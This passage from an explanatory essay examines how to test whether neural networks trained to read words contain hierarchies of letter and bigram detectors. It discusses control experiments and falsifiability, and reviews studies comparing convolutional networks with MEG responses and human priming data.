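A gradient only loosely constrains its explanation, as the later history of the bigram hypothesis shows. *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (Agrawal and Dehaene, 2024) says that brain imaging initially supported bigram coding. It then cites behavioural experiments and intracranial recordings which suggest that frequent bigrams contribute less to word recognition than researchers first thought, at least in the first 300 milliseconds or so. During that time, the recordings distinguish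 frequent letters only from rare letters and non-letters. Nobody has withdrawn the 2007 gradient, but Dehaene now explains reading differently.

### Strings that tell the networks apart

The two networks respond alike because resemblance to words and bigram frequency rise together across the grades. An experimenter can separate the two with strings that contain frequent bigrams but still have a resemblance score of 0.7. When these strings replace the frequent-letter strings, the late-layer response rises from 0.30 to 0.60 in Network A and stays at 0.34 in Network B. When the experimenter instead raises resemblance from 0.7 to 0.85 without adding frequent bigrams, the response stays at 0.30 in Network A and rises from 0.34 to 0.61 in Network B.

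This test is far more informative than the gradient. If 90% of A-type networks would show a rise with bigram frequency alone, and 5% of B-type networks would show one because of imperfect matching, then observing the rise increases the probability of type A from 51% to 95%.

The strings are hard to make, however, because frequent bigrams usually make a string more word-like, a correlation that Gagl and colleagues note. The experimenter must also match the strings on the kind of resemblance that the network responds to. If the network's score gives more weight to common bigrams than the experimenter's measure does, even Network B will respond more strongly to the new strings. Matching on several measures of resemblance reduces this risk.

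Another rival is the additive letter code of Agrawal and colleagues. For the common bigrams WH and QU and the rare ones WU and QH, it implies that

r(WH) + r(QU) = r(WU) + r(QH)

because each side has W and Q in first place and H and U in second. Detectors for common bigrams would make the left side larger. A threshold could do so too. If the sums are 2 and 6 on the left and 4 and 4 on the right, both sides add up to 8. If each unit then subtracts 3 and replaces negative results with zero, the left side gives 0 + 3 and the right side 1 + 1.

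The threshold example is a case of a wider problem that psychologists know from memory research. *Discourse on measurement* describes two manipulations that have independent, additive effects on the strength of a memory. The probability of recall does not rise linearly with strength, so the manipulations appear to interact when researchers measure recall. The gradient is also an interaction, between grade and depth, and in Network B it comes entirely from each layer's nonlinear scaling. Raising the late layer's ratios to the power of one-sixth gives the early layer's ratios and removes the gradient.

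A change in order is more robust evidence. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a rescaling that preserves order can remove an interaction whose lines do not cross, but not one in which the order changes. State-trace analysis builds on this idea by plotting one measure against another, with one point for each condition. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if a single process produces both measures, the points must fall on one line, which may be curved.

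For a network, the two measures can be the responses of the early and late layers. The four original grades fall on a single rising curve in both Network A and Network B, so they cannot distinguish the networks. A fifth class could mix invented characters with a fragment made of common bigrams, so that Network A's letter and bigram units both respond at half strength. Its early layer then gives 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.85 and its late layer 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.35, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 for frequent letters. The early layer therefore responds more to frequent letters, and the late layer responds more to the mixed strings. A single score cannot produce this reversal if each layer's response rises with the score.

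*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that points off the curve may mean either that there are two hidden variables or that the assumption of a steady rise was wrong. For example, the response in Gagl and colleagues' model peaks at intermediate word-likeness, so a single score could produce a reversal.

Agrawal and Dehaene tested single units with strings that contained one preferred letter among non-preferred letters, as in "xoxx". They independently varied the letter's position in the string (four places) and the string's position in the image (five places). A unit tied to one place in the image responds along a diagonal of the resulting grid, whereas a unit tied to one place in the string responds down a single column. If the strings had always appeared in the same location, the two kinds of unit would have been indistinguishable.

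### When a flat profile counts against a hierarchy

A detector hierarchy implies a selectivity gradient only if several assumptions about the measurement also hold. A flat profile therefore shows that the network has no such hierarchy, that at least one of the assumptions is false, or both.

Averaging can hide a small group of detectors. Suppose that 98% of a layer's units respond with 0.5 to every grade and the other 2% are quadrigram detectors, which respond with 1 to the top grade and 0 to the rest. The layer's mean response is then 0.51 to the top grade and 0.49 to every lower grade, a ratio of 0.96. Variation among strings can easily hide a difference this small, and units that respond less as the grade rises could cancel it. Examining units separately avoids this problem. So does selecting a group of units, but the selection must use different strings from the test. Even in pure noise,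 the units that happened to respond most to the top grade will show a rise on the strings used to select them.

Saturation also flattens a profile. Suppose each unit in a further layer pools the whole late layer of Network A, and its activation saturates as x/(x + 0.02), where x is the input. Inputs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 then produce responses of 0.83, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98. The slope of the ratio is only 0.05, half that of the early layer. Selectivity seems to fall at the end of the network, even though the layer before still has all its detectors.

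Many networks include a normalization step that rescales a layer's activations for each input. If this step always gives them the same average, the layer's mean cannot rise with the grade, whatever its units detect. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring before the rescaling. Dividing by r(l,K) can also make the ratio unstable if the top grade barely excites the layer. With responses of 0.01 to a lower grade and 0.02 to the top grade, the ratio is 0.5, but raising or lowering the top response by 0.01 changes it to 0.33 or 1. Reporting the undivided responses as well shows when this happens.

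Once experimenters have excluded these explanations, a flat profile is evidence only against a hierarchy of the parts they varied. For example, Agrawal and Dehaene describe units that respond to a letter at a certain place in the word, and a hierarchy of such units need not be sensitive to bigram frequency.

### What to compare the gradient with

A gradient can arise without any learning, because successive thresholds can amplify a small difference between stimuli. Suppose that false-font strings contain slightly less ink than letter strings, so that the first layer's response is 0.8 to false fonts and 1.0 to letters. If the second layer subtracts a threshold of 0.5, its responses are 0.3 and 0.5, and the ratio between them falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If a third layer subtracts a threshold of 0.2, its responses are 0.1 and 0.3, and the ratio falls to 0.33.

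As a precaution, researchers can match the grades for amount of ink, number of strokes, contrast and size. But they can only match the properties they think of, so they also need networks in which the supposed mechanism cannot exist. An untrained network has the same architecture but random weights, so any gradient it shows comes from the architecture and the stimuli.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how this kind of control was applied to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced almost the same maps as before. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. People find edges meaningful,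 so the maps had looked convincing regardless of what the network was doing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* makes the same case for the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without proper statistical correction found "responses" in its brain. Similarly, the paper analyses 300 sentences from film reviews in a BERT model with random weights and finds activity patterns that correlate with whether a review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network are harder to rule out. A gradient could easily be such an effect, since a significant t-value only means that the slope grows more than it would by chance.

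Such a control needs few random networks. If a trained network has a steeper gradient than all 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

A network trained on photographs but not on written words is a stricter comparison. Agrawal and Dehaene trained some networks on 1,000 categories of photographs and others on the same photographs plus 1,000 written words, for an equivalent time. In the second-to-last layer, the networks trained only on photographs had on average 4.2 units that responded more strongly to a script than to things such as faces and objects, compared with 40 to 100 in the networks also trained on words. Since the photographs were the same, training on words explains the difference. However, this control cannot distinguish Network A from Network B, because both could result from training on words.

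*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends randomizing one block of layers at a time, shuffling the labels and testing partly trained networks. Its most useful suggestion for claim (b) is to apply a random rotation to a layer's activations. A rotation preserves the distances between the layer's responses to different strings but mixes the units. If an analysis finds equally good "bigram units" after a rotation, it has not shown that the original units are special.

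Controls must also be comparable in strength. *What Would Falsify It? (2026)* tested mechanistic claims about how three language models explain themselves. It edited activations thought to carry a cue and compared the effects with those of control edits. Some control edits were less than half as large as the cue edit, which may be why they had almost no effect, and another was about 1.9 times as large. When the same criterion, fixed in advance, was applied to all three models, the claim failed in each. A test with graded strings likewise needs a control series whose images differ from grade to grade as much as the test images do.

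Fixing the statistics in advance also removes the temptation, specific to this design, to leave out an inconvenient grade, choose other layers or call a weaker trend a gradient after seeing the data. Vinckier and colleagues had reasons for leaving the false fonts out of their contrasts, but readers cannot tell what they would have done if the false fonts had fitted the prediction. *Polymorphism Is Rotation (2026)* argues that setting a numerical bar beforehand stops researchers from quietly weakening a claim that misses it. According to the paper, three of the project's most useful results came from clear failures to meet such a bar.

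### Falsifiability is not enough

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They illustrate the remedy by rewriting one hypothesis in four versions:

- Very weak: selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, since it is unclear what "foundation" means.
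- Weak: if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. They could fail to find any, but finding some would say little without a baseline.
- Average: silencing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- Strong: silencing neurons selective for, say, curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks instead rely on patterns across many neurons, silencing those patterns should do more damage.

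The prediction of a gradient resembles the weak version, in that it is falsifiable but Network B passes it anyway. The strong version is better mainly because it includes a rival hypothesis and a result that would favour one over the other. A hypothesis about graded strings can do the same. For example, among strings that resemble words equally, frequent bigrams should raise the late layer's ratio by at least 0.2 in networks trained to read and by less than 0.05 in networks trained only on photographs. The rise should come from units selected with other strings, and it should vanish when the experimenter removes the connections from letter detectors to those units. If the rise survives the removal, claim (c) is false for this network, even though the network is sensitive to bigrams.

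Leavitt and Morcos also doubt that selectivity in single neurons matters much. In an earlier study, they trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity, a measure of how much a unit's response varies between the categories the network must distinguish. The penalty did little harm to performance and improved it in some networks. A steep gradient might therefore have little to do with how well a network performs its task. But the result does not extend to part detectors. A curve detector responds to wheels, cups and faces alike, so it can have low class selectivity and still be a good detector. Leavitt and Morcos point out elsewhere in the paper that even the strong hypothesis has a limit, because silencing neurons in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place.

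One reply is that a strict demand for falsifiable hypotheses could stifle exploration. Leavitt and Morcos agree that intuition is indispensable as a first step, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations. An unexpected gradient is a good reason to run another experiment, as long as that experiment uses new strings and new networks.

Simplicity, which some would use to choose between explanations that fit equally well, barely helps in the invented example. Network A has six free numbers (three shares in each of two layers), and Network B has five (three scores and two powers). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar problem in real analyses, where many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers keep only those that are accurate and minimal. It recommends reporting every explanation the evidence allows. For a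 gradient, that means reporting the single-score explanation alongside the hierarchy.

A selectivity gradient is not a mechanistic explanation by the standard in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), because it does not trace a continuous causal chain from input to result. The standard also requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it and make testable predictions. Other methods also fall short. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of interpretability methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from a network's activations, is rated reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable.

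*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* asks for benchmarks on which researchers already know the right answer. These would be fairly easy to build for graded tests. Researchers could set the weights of one network by hand to make it work like Network A, and train or construct another to work like Network B. Colleagues who don't know which is which would then analyse both. If their analysis could not tell the two apart, it should not be trusted to identify detectors in a network nobody understands.

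## Graded letter strings shown to networks trained to read

Networks A and B are hypothetical, but since 2021 researchers have run graded tests on real networks trained to recognise images of written words.

### An image classifier learns 1,000 words

Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, asked why the VWFA appears in nearly the same place in every reader. They considered two hypotheses, which could both be true. Neuronal recycling, which the LCD model assumes, is the hypothesis that reading takes over cortex used for object recognition. Biased connectivity is the hypothesis that reading takes over one particular part of that cortex because it is already connected to language areas.

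CORnet-Z, their convolutional network, is loosely modelled on the visual cortex. It first learned to classify pictures of objects and scenes, and then 1,000 written words that varied in position, size, font and case. CEA's *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary from the French research organisation where part of the team works, describes how they simulated biased connections. In one version, every unit in the dense layer, the last before the output, connects to every output unit. In the other, only some dense units connect to the outputs for words, and these represent the future VWFA.

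After training, a small set of units responded selectively to words, whatever their case, font or size. The network reproduced many known properties of the VWFA, especially when it had biased connections. These included the graded response, in which strings closer to real words produced stronger responses, as they had in the left hemisphere of the readers in 2007.

CORnet-Z has no information about sounds or meanings, so feedback from language areas cannot explain its rise. The rise in the human experiment, which was suspected to come from such feedback, could therefore have a purely visual explanation, although the brain may still use feedback where the network does not. CEA notes that representations of speech sounds influence visual cortex in people, and that a model of this influence would need a more complex, recurrent architecture, in which signals can also travel backwards.

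The rise does not distinguish fragment detectors from a general resemblance to words, for the same reason as in Networks A and B. Units chosen because they respond more to words than to other images will probably also respond more strongly to word-like strings, whichever explanation is right. A rise in one group of late units also does not establish a selectivity gradient without a comparison with earlier layers.

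Hannagan and colleagues also fitted an encoding model, a formula that predicts a unit's response from properties of the string such as its letters and their positions. They fitted it to responses to real words and then applied it to other strings. Its predictions were less accurate for strings with frequent bigrams than for those with frequent quadrigrams, and least accurate for strings with only frequent letters. If each unit added up a fixed contribution from every letter, a formula fitted to words should work for any string of letters. The decline therefore suggests that the units respond to more than a sum of letters, though not necessarily to bigrams or quadrigrams. A threshold could again be responsible, because a formula fitted to words would predict responses to non-words where the unit in fact gives none.

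### What silencing the word units adds

When Hannagan and colleagues ablated (silenced) the reading-selective units, the network developed a deficit specific to reading, which they compare to the effect of damage to the VWFA. The deficit shows that the rest of the network uses these units' responses, whereas measurements of activation, graded or not, can only show what the units respond to.

What the deficit shows about learning depends on the wiring. If only 50 of the 500 dense units connect to the word outputs, silencing those 50 cuts every path from the image to the word outputs, so the network cannot name any words, whatever the units had detected. In the fully connected version, word recognition could in principle have used all 500 units, so the same deficit would show that the network had learned to rely on those 50.

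The graded response is consistent with claim (a), that later layers are more selective for complex inputs. Ablation provides only part of the evidence that claim (b) requires, because it shows that the units matter for reading but not which letters or fragments they detect. Hannagan and colleagues inferred from the responses of single units that some detect letters at particular places in a word and others detect bigrams, but Agrawal and Dehaene later found that letter positions fit better than bigrams. Claim (c) remains open because silencing the late units does not show how they compute their responses. The study's two obvious controls, the network before it saw any words and the network without biased connections, were not designed to test whether units respond to fragments or to a string's resemblance to words.

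*Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025) repeats the ablation in newer models that process both pictures and text. It selects the units that respond most strongly to images of words compared with other images, and finds that silencing them impairs reading but spares general visual reasoning.

### Brain responses at 100, 150 and 400 milliseconds

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) can follow the stages of reading as they happen because it records, millisecond by millisecond, the magnetic fields that large groups of active neurons produce. Scanners that measure blood oxygen are too slow for this, since blood flow changes over seconds. Van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, compared the layers of a network with three MEG responses.

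They used recordings that Vartiainen and colleagues had published in 2011. Fifteen Finnish speakers had looked at words, pseudowords, consonant strings, symbol strings, and words embedded in visual noise. There were 112 strings of each kind, each seven or eight characters long and shown for 300 milliseconds. The task was again easy, as participants only pressed a button when a string appeared twice in a row. The table shows the three responses in the left hemisphere and the layers that matched them in the final version of the network.

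| Response | Peak | Place | Pattern | Matching layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | about 100 ms | back of the brain | strongest for words in noise | convolution layers |
| Type II | about 150 ms | occipitotemporal cortex | stronger for letters than for symbols, weak for words in noise | fully connected layers |
| N400m | about 400 ms | temporal cortex | stronger for words and pseudowords than for consonants | output layer |

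Four of the five kinds of string form a coarse graded series, from symbols through consonants and pseudowords to words. The fifth, words in noise, falls outside this series and helps distinguish stages that respond to edges from stages that respond to letters. Words in noise contain the most visual detail but are harder to read than plain words, so a stage that responds to edges should respond more strongly to them than to plain words, while a stage that responds to letters should do the reverse.

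In the brain, the preference does reverse between the type I and type II responses, so the type II response cannot be, for instance, just an amplified type I response. The later stage could still reflect a single score for how readable or word-like a string is.

### Six versions of one network

Older models of reading could not simulate this experiment because their input consisted of ready-made letters or a fixed set of line segments, which could not represent visual noise or unfamiliar symbols. Van Vliet and colleagues therefore used VGG-11, a standard image classifier that takes pixels as input. It has five convolution layers, followed by two fully connected layers (in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer) and an output layer.

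After the network had learned to classify photographs, van Vliet and colleagues trained it on about a million images of Finnish words in 15 fonts, in various sizes and tilted by up to 20 degrees. The training set contained no pseudowords, consonant strings or symbol strings, so the network's responses to them show how it behaves when word recognition fails.

For each image, they squared the activations in a layer, added the squares and took the square root. This gives one number per layer, similar to the mean activation in the calculation above but with more weight on strongly active units. They then standardised the numbers within each layer, so they compared only which strings excite a layer more than others.

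The version trained only on photographs failed. Words in noise strongly activated its first layer, and this activation carried through every later layer, so the whole network's response resembled type I. This is expected in a network that cannot read, and it also shows that a stimulus property, here the number of edges, can pass through many layers without letter detectors.

Training on 250 words made the later layers distinguish letters from symbols, but they still responded too strongly to noise. Adding a small random number to every activation made these layers respond less to words in noise than to any other kind of string, and the network recognised words as well as before. Van Vliet and colleagues suggest that this randomness forces units to learn to separate letter shapes from irrelevant signals, when otherwise they would only need to find features that tell one letter from another.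 The effect also required batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activation using statistics gathered during training.

This version still had no layer like the N400m, because pseudowords activated the network less than words did. The pseudowords resembled words that Finnish speakers know, but most of those words were not among the network's 250. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the network had layers matching all three responses.

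With 10,000 words, consonant strings now excited the output layer almost as much as words did. van Vliet and colleagues solved this by showing common words more often than rare ones. Showing words in strict proportion to their frequency would have filled the training set with a handful of very common words, so they raised each word's frequency to the power 0.2. A word a thousand times as common as another then appears about four times as often (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4). This final version matched all three responses, and did so again when they retrained it from different random starting points.

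Every version trained on words recognised more than 99% of new word images. Reading accuracy would therefore not have distinguished them, even though some responded to noise, pseudowords and consonants quite differently from a human brain.

### How much the match is worth

The control networks support the view that training on words produced the later stages. With random weights, or after training on photographs alone, every layer behaved like the type I response, so the architecture and the images do not by themselves explain the late preference for letters. Pretraining on photographs was unnecessary, since a network trained on words from scratch could also match all three responses.

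The architecture does matter, however. With one fewer convolution layer or one fewer fully connected layer, the network no longer suppressed noise enough to match the type II response or the N400m. With an extra convolution layer, no layer matched the type II response. An extra fully connected layer did little harm. van Vliet and colleagues think that the best number of convolution layers depends on the size of the images, because each layer roughly doubles the area from which a unit receives input. If so, the number that worked is weak evidence of how many stages the brain has.

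A more serious reservation is that van Vliet and colleagues adjusted the noise, vocabulary and training set over several rounds until the network matched the three responses. They openly describe this process as iterative, and it is a reasonable way to find out what a model needs, but the resulting match was not a prediction that could have failed.

The number of stimuli also overstates how much the network had to match. Its activity correlated well with the brain responses across all strings, but almost entirely because of differences between the five kinds of string. Among strings of the same kind, the correlation was not significant. Van Vliet and colleagues point out that the original experiment deliberately kept differences within each kind small. Even so, each layer in effect has to reproduce the order of five averages, and there are eight layers in which to look for a match. Matching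 layers to brain responses also involved judgement. Van Vliet and colleagues assign both fully connected layers to the type II response in their results, but say in their discussion that the second of these layers resembles the N400m.

They had good reasons not to rely on a common, more automatic measure, which fits a regression that predicts brain activity from all the activations in a layer. By this measure, the network that had only seen photographs did almost as well as the one that could read, and every layer of both could predict activity at key places along the visual pathway. The regression can give each unit whatever weight improves the prediction, so it can predict well from a layer even when the layer as a whole responds in the wrong order. Comparing responses to different kinds of string showed a difference between the networks that the regression missed.

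### Frequent bigrams without frequent letters

Van Vliet and colleagues tried further contrasts after settling on the final network, and these are stronger evidence because the network had not been adjusted to fit them. Some came from an older finding about noise. Both the type I and type II responses grow when an image of pure noise becomes noisier, but when the image contains letters, more noise weakens the type II response and leaves the type I response unchanged. The network behaved similarly, and the change occurred between the convolution layers and the fully connected ones.

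The contrast most relevant to the detector hierarchy is bigram frequency. Van Vliet and colleagues made 10,000 strings of four bigrams each. To separate bigram frequency from letter frequency, they selected 50 common bigrams with the least frequent letters and 50 uncommon bigrams with the most frequent letters, then corrected statistically for the remaining overlap. The later convolution layers and the fully connected layers were sensitive to both bigram frequency and letter frequency. Intracranial recordings in humans have found both effects in occipitotemporal cortex but not further back, which fits the order of the layers.

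This is a cleaner version of the step from grade 3 to grade 4 in the 2007 experiment. It shows that the network's response to letter pairs is not just a response to common letters. But strings of common letter pairs also look more like Finnish words, and van Vliet and colleagues did not match the strings for this resemblance, so Network B could pass the same test.

Their own explanation of the output layer resembles Network B. Each output unit stands for one word but also responds partly to words with similar spelling. A pseudoword has no unit of its own, but it can excite many units for similar words, which together produce as much activity as a real word does. A consonant string resembles few words, so it excites few units. The last step of the gradient, from consonant strings to pseudowords, therefore does not require units that detect fragments, as long as the preceding layer supplies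 enough information about spelling.

If similar words raise the activity of the output layer, a word with many close neighbours should excite it more than a word with few. But when van Vliet and colleagues counted how many words in the vocabulary differ from each word by one letter, they found that no layer was sensitive to this number. The count may be too crude, since long words often have no neighbour that close but still share most of their letters with many words. The distance to the 20 closest words, which Gagl and colleagues used, is a finer measure of similarity and would be a better test.

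### What the reviewers questioned

In the journal's published reviews, one reviewer objected that many algorithms can recognise text, and that nobody had shown that this one makes the same mistakes as people. The reviewer wanted that shown before any comparison with brain activity. Van Vliet and colleagues replied that the three responses are themselves a pattern of behaviour, observed at intermediate stages instead of at the end. This is a fair answer for the stages they modelled, but it does not show whether the network would confuse the same words as a human reader.

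The same reviewer pointed out that no layer was sensitive to word frequency, although every major recording method shows strong brain responses to it. Showing common words more often during training had not changed this. Van Vliet and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on feedback, which their network lacks. The late layers also responded less to larger print, whereas the reviewer expected late stages of reading to ignore such visual differences. In response, van Vliet and colleagues cite studies in which larger print did reduce brain activity around the time of the N400m.

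Another reviewer asked about timing. The layers match the three responses in the right order, but the distance between layers does not correspond to the time between responses. The type II and N400m stages are one layer apart in the network but some 200 milliseconds apart in the brain. Van Vliet and colleagues could not explain what the brain does during that time, although they mention that signals may have to travel back and forth before a response settles.

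After the revision, one reviewer found the paper much more convincing, but the reviewer who had raised the question of mistakes wrote that it had not addressed these concerns. The disagreement is partly about what the network is for. The network fails on several well-known effects as a complete model of reading, but van Vliet and colleagues present it only as a model of the first pass from pixels to a word form.

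For that first pass, the study provides good evidence for claim (a), with suitable control networks and a change in order between early and late layers. It provides none for claim (b), because it adds up the activity of whole layers. On claim (c), van Vliet and colleagues write that the growing receptive fields enforce a hierarchy from edges to line segments to parts of letters. The architecture forces each layer to work with the previous layer's output and limits how much of a letter can affect an early unit, but it does not force any unit to become a detector for a letter part. Van Vliet and colleagues did not look for such units.

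### Similarity to a single word

Testing whether networks make human-like mistakes requires data on human behaviour, and priming experiments provide some. A prime flashes up before a target string, and the participant decides whether the target is a word. Participants answer faster when the prime resembles the target, so the time saved measures how similar the two strings are to a reader.

Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, used a large public collection of such data, the Form Priming Project. It covers more than 900 participants, 420 six-letter target words and 28 ways of turning a target into a prime. The table shows some of these ways applied to the target DESIGN.

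| Change to the target | Prime | Time saved (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | design | 42.7 |
| Last two letters swapped | desing | 32.5 |
| Two middle letters swapped | desgin | 31.4 |
| Only half of the word | des | 25.8 |
| Two middle letters replaced | dewvgn | 14.9 |
| Halves swapped | igndes | 8.8 |
| Reversed except for the first letter | dngise | 2.9 |

Each series in this graded stimulus set approaches one particular word, whereas the grades in the 2007 experiment approached written French in general. Human reaction times, rather than the experimenter's theory, determine the order of the grades.

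The order constrains theories of how readers code letters. People save twice as much time with "desgin" as with "dewvgn", though both have four of the six letters in the right place. A code that only checks each place should treat them alike, but a code based on ordered pairs of letters explains the difference. If every pair counts, however far apart its letters are, DESIGN contains 15 pairs, of which "desgin" keeps 14 and "dewvgn" keeps 6. Psychologists have built several such codes by hand, along with others that record letter order in different ways.

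Yin and colleagues asked whether networks would get the order right without any such code. They trained seven convolutional networks and four vision transformers, all pretrained on photographs, to recognise 1,000 English words, using 5,000 images of each word. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across an image, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence every other. All eleven networks reached accuracies between 98.2% and 100%.

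To measure how similar a prime and its target are to a network, they compared the activations that the two images produce in the second-to-last layer. If **a** and **b** are the two lists of activations, their cosine similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where the numerator adds up the products of matching activations and the denominator contains the lengths of the two lists. Two units with activations of 3 and 1 for the prime and 1 and 3 for the target give 6/10 = 0.6. Activations of 3 and 1 for the prime and 6 and 2 for the target give 1, because only the pattern counts and not its strength.

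Yin and colleagues then used Kendall's τ to compare the order of the 28 kinds of prime in each network with their order in people. τ is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The convolutional networks scored between 0.49 and 0.71. If ties are ignored, a τ of 0.71 means that people and the network order about 86% of pairs of prime types the same way, compared with 50% by chance. These networks did about as well as the hand-built codes and the psychological models of word recognition, and often better. The transformers scored only 0.25 to 0.38, which corresponds to agreement on 63% to 69% of pairs.

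The one large, consistent error was that all of the convolutional networks underestimated how much half a word helps as a prime. In other respects they did better than the psychological models, which treat any two different letters as equally different. When a prime replaced one letter of the target, the similarity between prime and target in all eleven networks depended on how much the new letter looked like the old one. The correlations with human ratings were between 0.2 and 0.61. Human priming also depends on how letters look.

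Similarity calculated directly from the pixels did not correlate significantly with human priming, so the images alone do not explain the result. Convolutional networks trained only on photographs did much worse than those also trained on words. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 random six-letter strings, a control that the other two studies lack. These networks must distinguish letters and their order but can learn nothing about English spelling, so this control can separate the effect of reading letters from the effect of reading words. Yin and colleagues conclude that the good performance came from combining a convolutional architecture with training on English words.

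For claim (a), the study measures only the pixels and the second-to-last layer, and the human order is present only in that layer. So the order emerges somewhere in the network, but two points can't show whether it emerges gradually. Cosine similarity can't test claims (b) and (c), because it doesn't change when the activations are rotated. A layer with a separate unit for each letter or bigram could score the same as a layer with no interpretable units at all. The success of the convolutional networks therefore doesn't favour bigram detectors over letter positions, even though both kinds of code were among the models they were compared with.

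Yin and colleagues are also cautious about the match because of an argument that Bowers, one of the three, has made elsewhere. He argues that networks can predict brain activity or behaviour by using information that merely correlates with what people use, such as the texture of objects where people rely on shape. The 28 kinds of prime make this less likely than ordinary photographs would, because psychologists designed them to separate rival theories of letter coding. Other primes might still reveal a difference, as the half-words did.

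The poor result for transformers calls for similar caution, because the four transformers are variants of one design, all trained in the same way. Yin and colleagues also do not know which feature of convolutional networks makes them more human-like in this task. Repeating the comparison in every layer could help. If an earlier layer of a transformer matched human priming as well as the convolutional networks do, the low scores would reflect the choice of layer rather than how transformers read.

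## What the word-selective units respond to

Layer totals and similarity scores cannot show what a single unit detects, so Agrawal and Dehaene examined a reading network unit by unit. They describe a code made of single letters and the blank spaces around a word, whereas the LCD model's code uses pairs and longer runs of letters. In earlier studies of other letter-reading networks, one team counted dozens of bigram-selective units and another found none.

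### A network with a reading region

The network was CORnet-Z, the same design as in the 2021 study of word recognition. Its four convolutional stages are named after the visual areas they stand for: V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects). Each stage consists of channels, which are sets of units with the same weights, one unit at each point of a grid laid over the image. IT has 512 channels on a 7-by-7 grid. A further stage, avgIT, averages each IT channel over its 49 points, so it has 512 units and no weights of its own.

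Agrawal and Dehaene trained the network on 1,000 categories of photographs and then also on 1,000 words, with about 1.3 million images of each kind. The word images varied in position, size, font and case. The French version, which they analyzed, correctly identified 88.2% of new word images in three fonts that were not in its training images.

Units specialised for reading were identified with a localizer, a fixed contrast that picks out units for further study. A unit counted as word-selective if it responded more to words than to faces, houses, bodies and tools, by at least three standard deviations. The share of such units rose from 0.02% in V1 to 0.6% in V2, 1.76% in V4, 3.61% in IT and 13.6% in avgIT. The step from IT to avgIT involves no further learning, because avgIT only averages, and the number of word-selective units falls from roughly 900 to about 70.

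The rise supports claim (a), that later layers are more selective, for words versus other images. It does not show that the units detect letters, because the words were on a plain background and many of the other images were ordinary photographs. A unit that merely prefers dark strokes next to empty space might also count as word-selective.

### Predicting a unit from letters and places

Agrawal and Dehaene tested how well a word's letters and their positions predict the activation of the word-selective units in avgIT. They coded each of 1,000 words as 208 ones and zeros, marking which combinations of 26 letters and 8 positions it contained. A regression then gave each combination a weight, and the predicted activation was the sum of the weights for the combinations in the word. The fitting method pushes weights towards zero unless they improve the prediction.

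This formula captured much of the variation between words. Some units responded to a letter anywhere in the word, but most responded to one or several letters at a particular place.

The letters of WORD occupy places 1 to 4 if they are numbered from the beginning. If each letter is numbered from the nearer edge, W and O take the first two of the eight places, and R and D take the last two. Numbering from both edges predicted the units' responses better than numbering from the beginning alone or from the centre of the word. The words appeared in the middle of the image, so numbering from the centre is close to recording each letter's position in the image. Its poorer fit was an early sign of an ordinal position code, in which a unit responds to a letter at a given place in the word, wherever the word lies in the image.

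The units were sharply tuned to the first two and last two letter positions but only broadly tuned to the middle ones. This would explain why people can read words with jumbled middle letters more easily than words with misplaced first or last letters.

The regression, however, compared three ways of numbering letter positions and did not test letters against bigrams. Agrawal and Dehaene cite the 2021 study for the claim that letter positions fit network units better than bigrams do. They do not identify what else drove the units in that study besides a sum of letters.

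### Moving the letter and moving the word

The 5-by-4 test, the grid of strings mentioned earlier, separates a letter's place in the word from its position in the image. For every word-selective unit in every layer, Agrawal and Dehaene presented each letter at eight image positions and noted which letter excited the unit most and which least. If these letters were *o* and *x*, they made the strings oxxx, xoxx, xxox and xxxo and showed each one at five image positions. The table gives the image position of the *o* in all 20 cases.

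| First letter at position | oxxx | xoxx | xxox | xxxo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A unit tied to image position 4 is active along the diagonal of 4s, and a unit tied to the beginning of a word is active down the whole first column. Agrawal and Dehaene sorted the units with a program to avoid picking the clearest examples by eye. The program marked each cell as active or inactive, using a threshold based on 30% of the range between the unit's weakest and strongest responses, and then looked for rows, columns and diagonals.

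| Layer | Image position | Ordinal position | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| V2 | 46.5% | 7.8% | 45.7% |
| V4 | 56.0% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| IT | 20.8% | 37.3% | 41.9% |
| avgIT | 3.4% | 83.1% | 13.5% |

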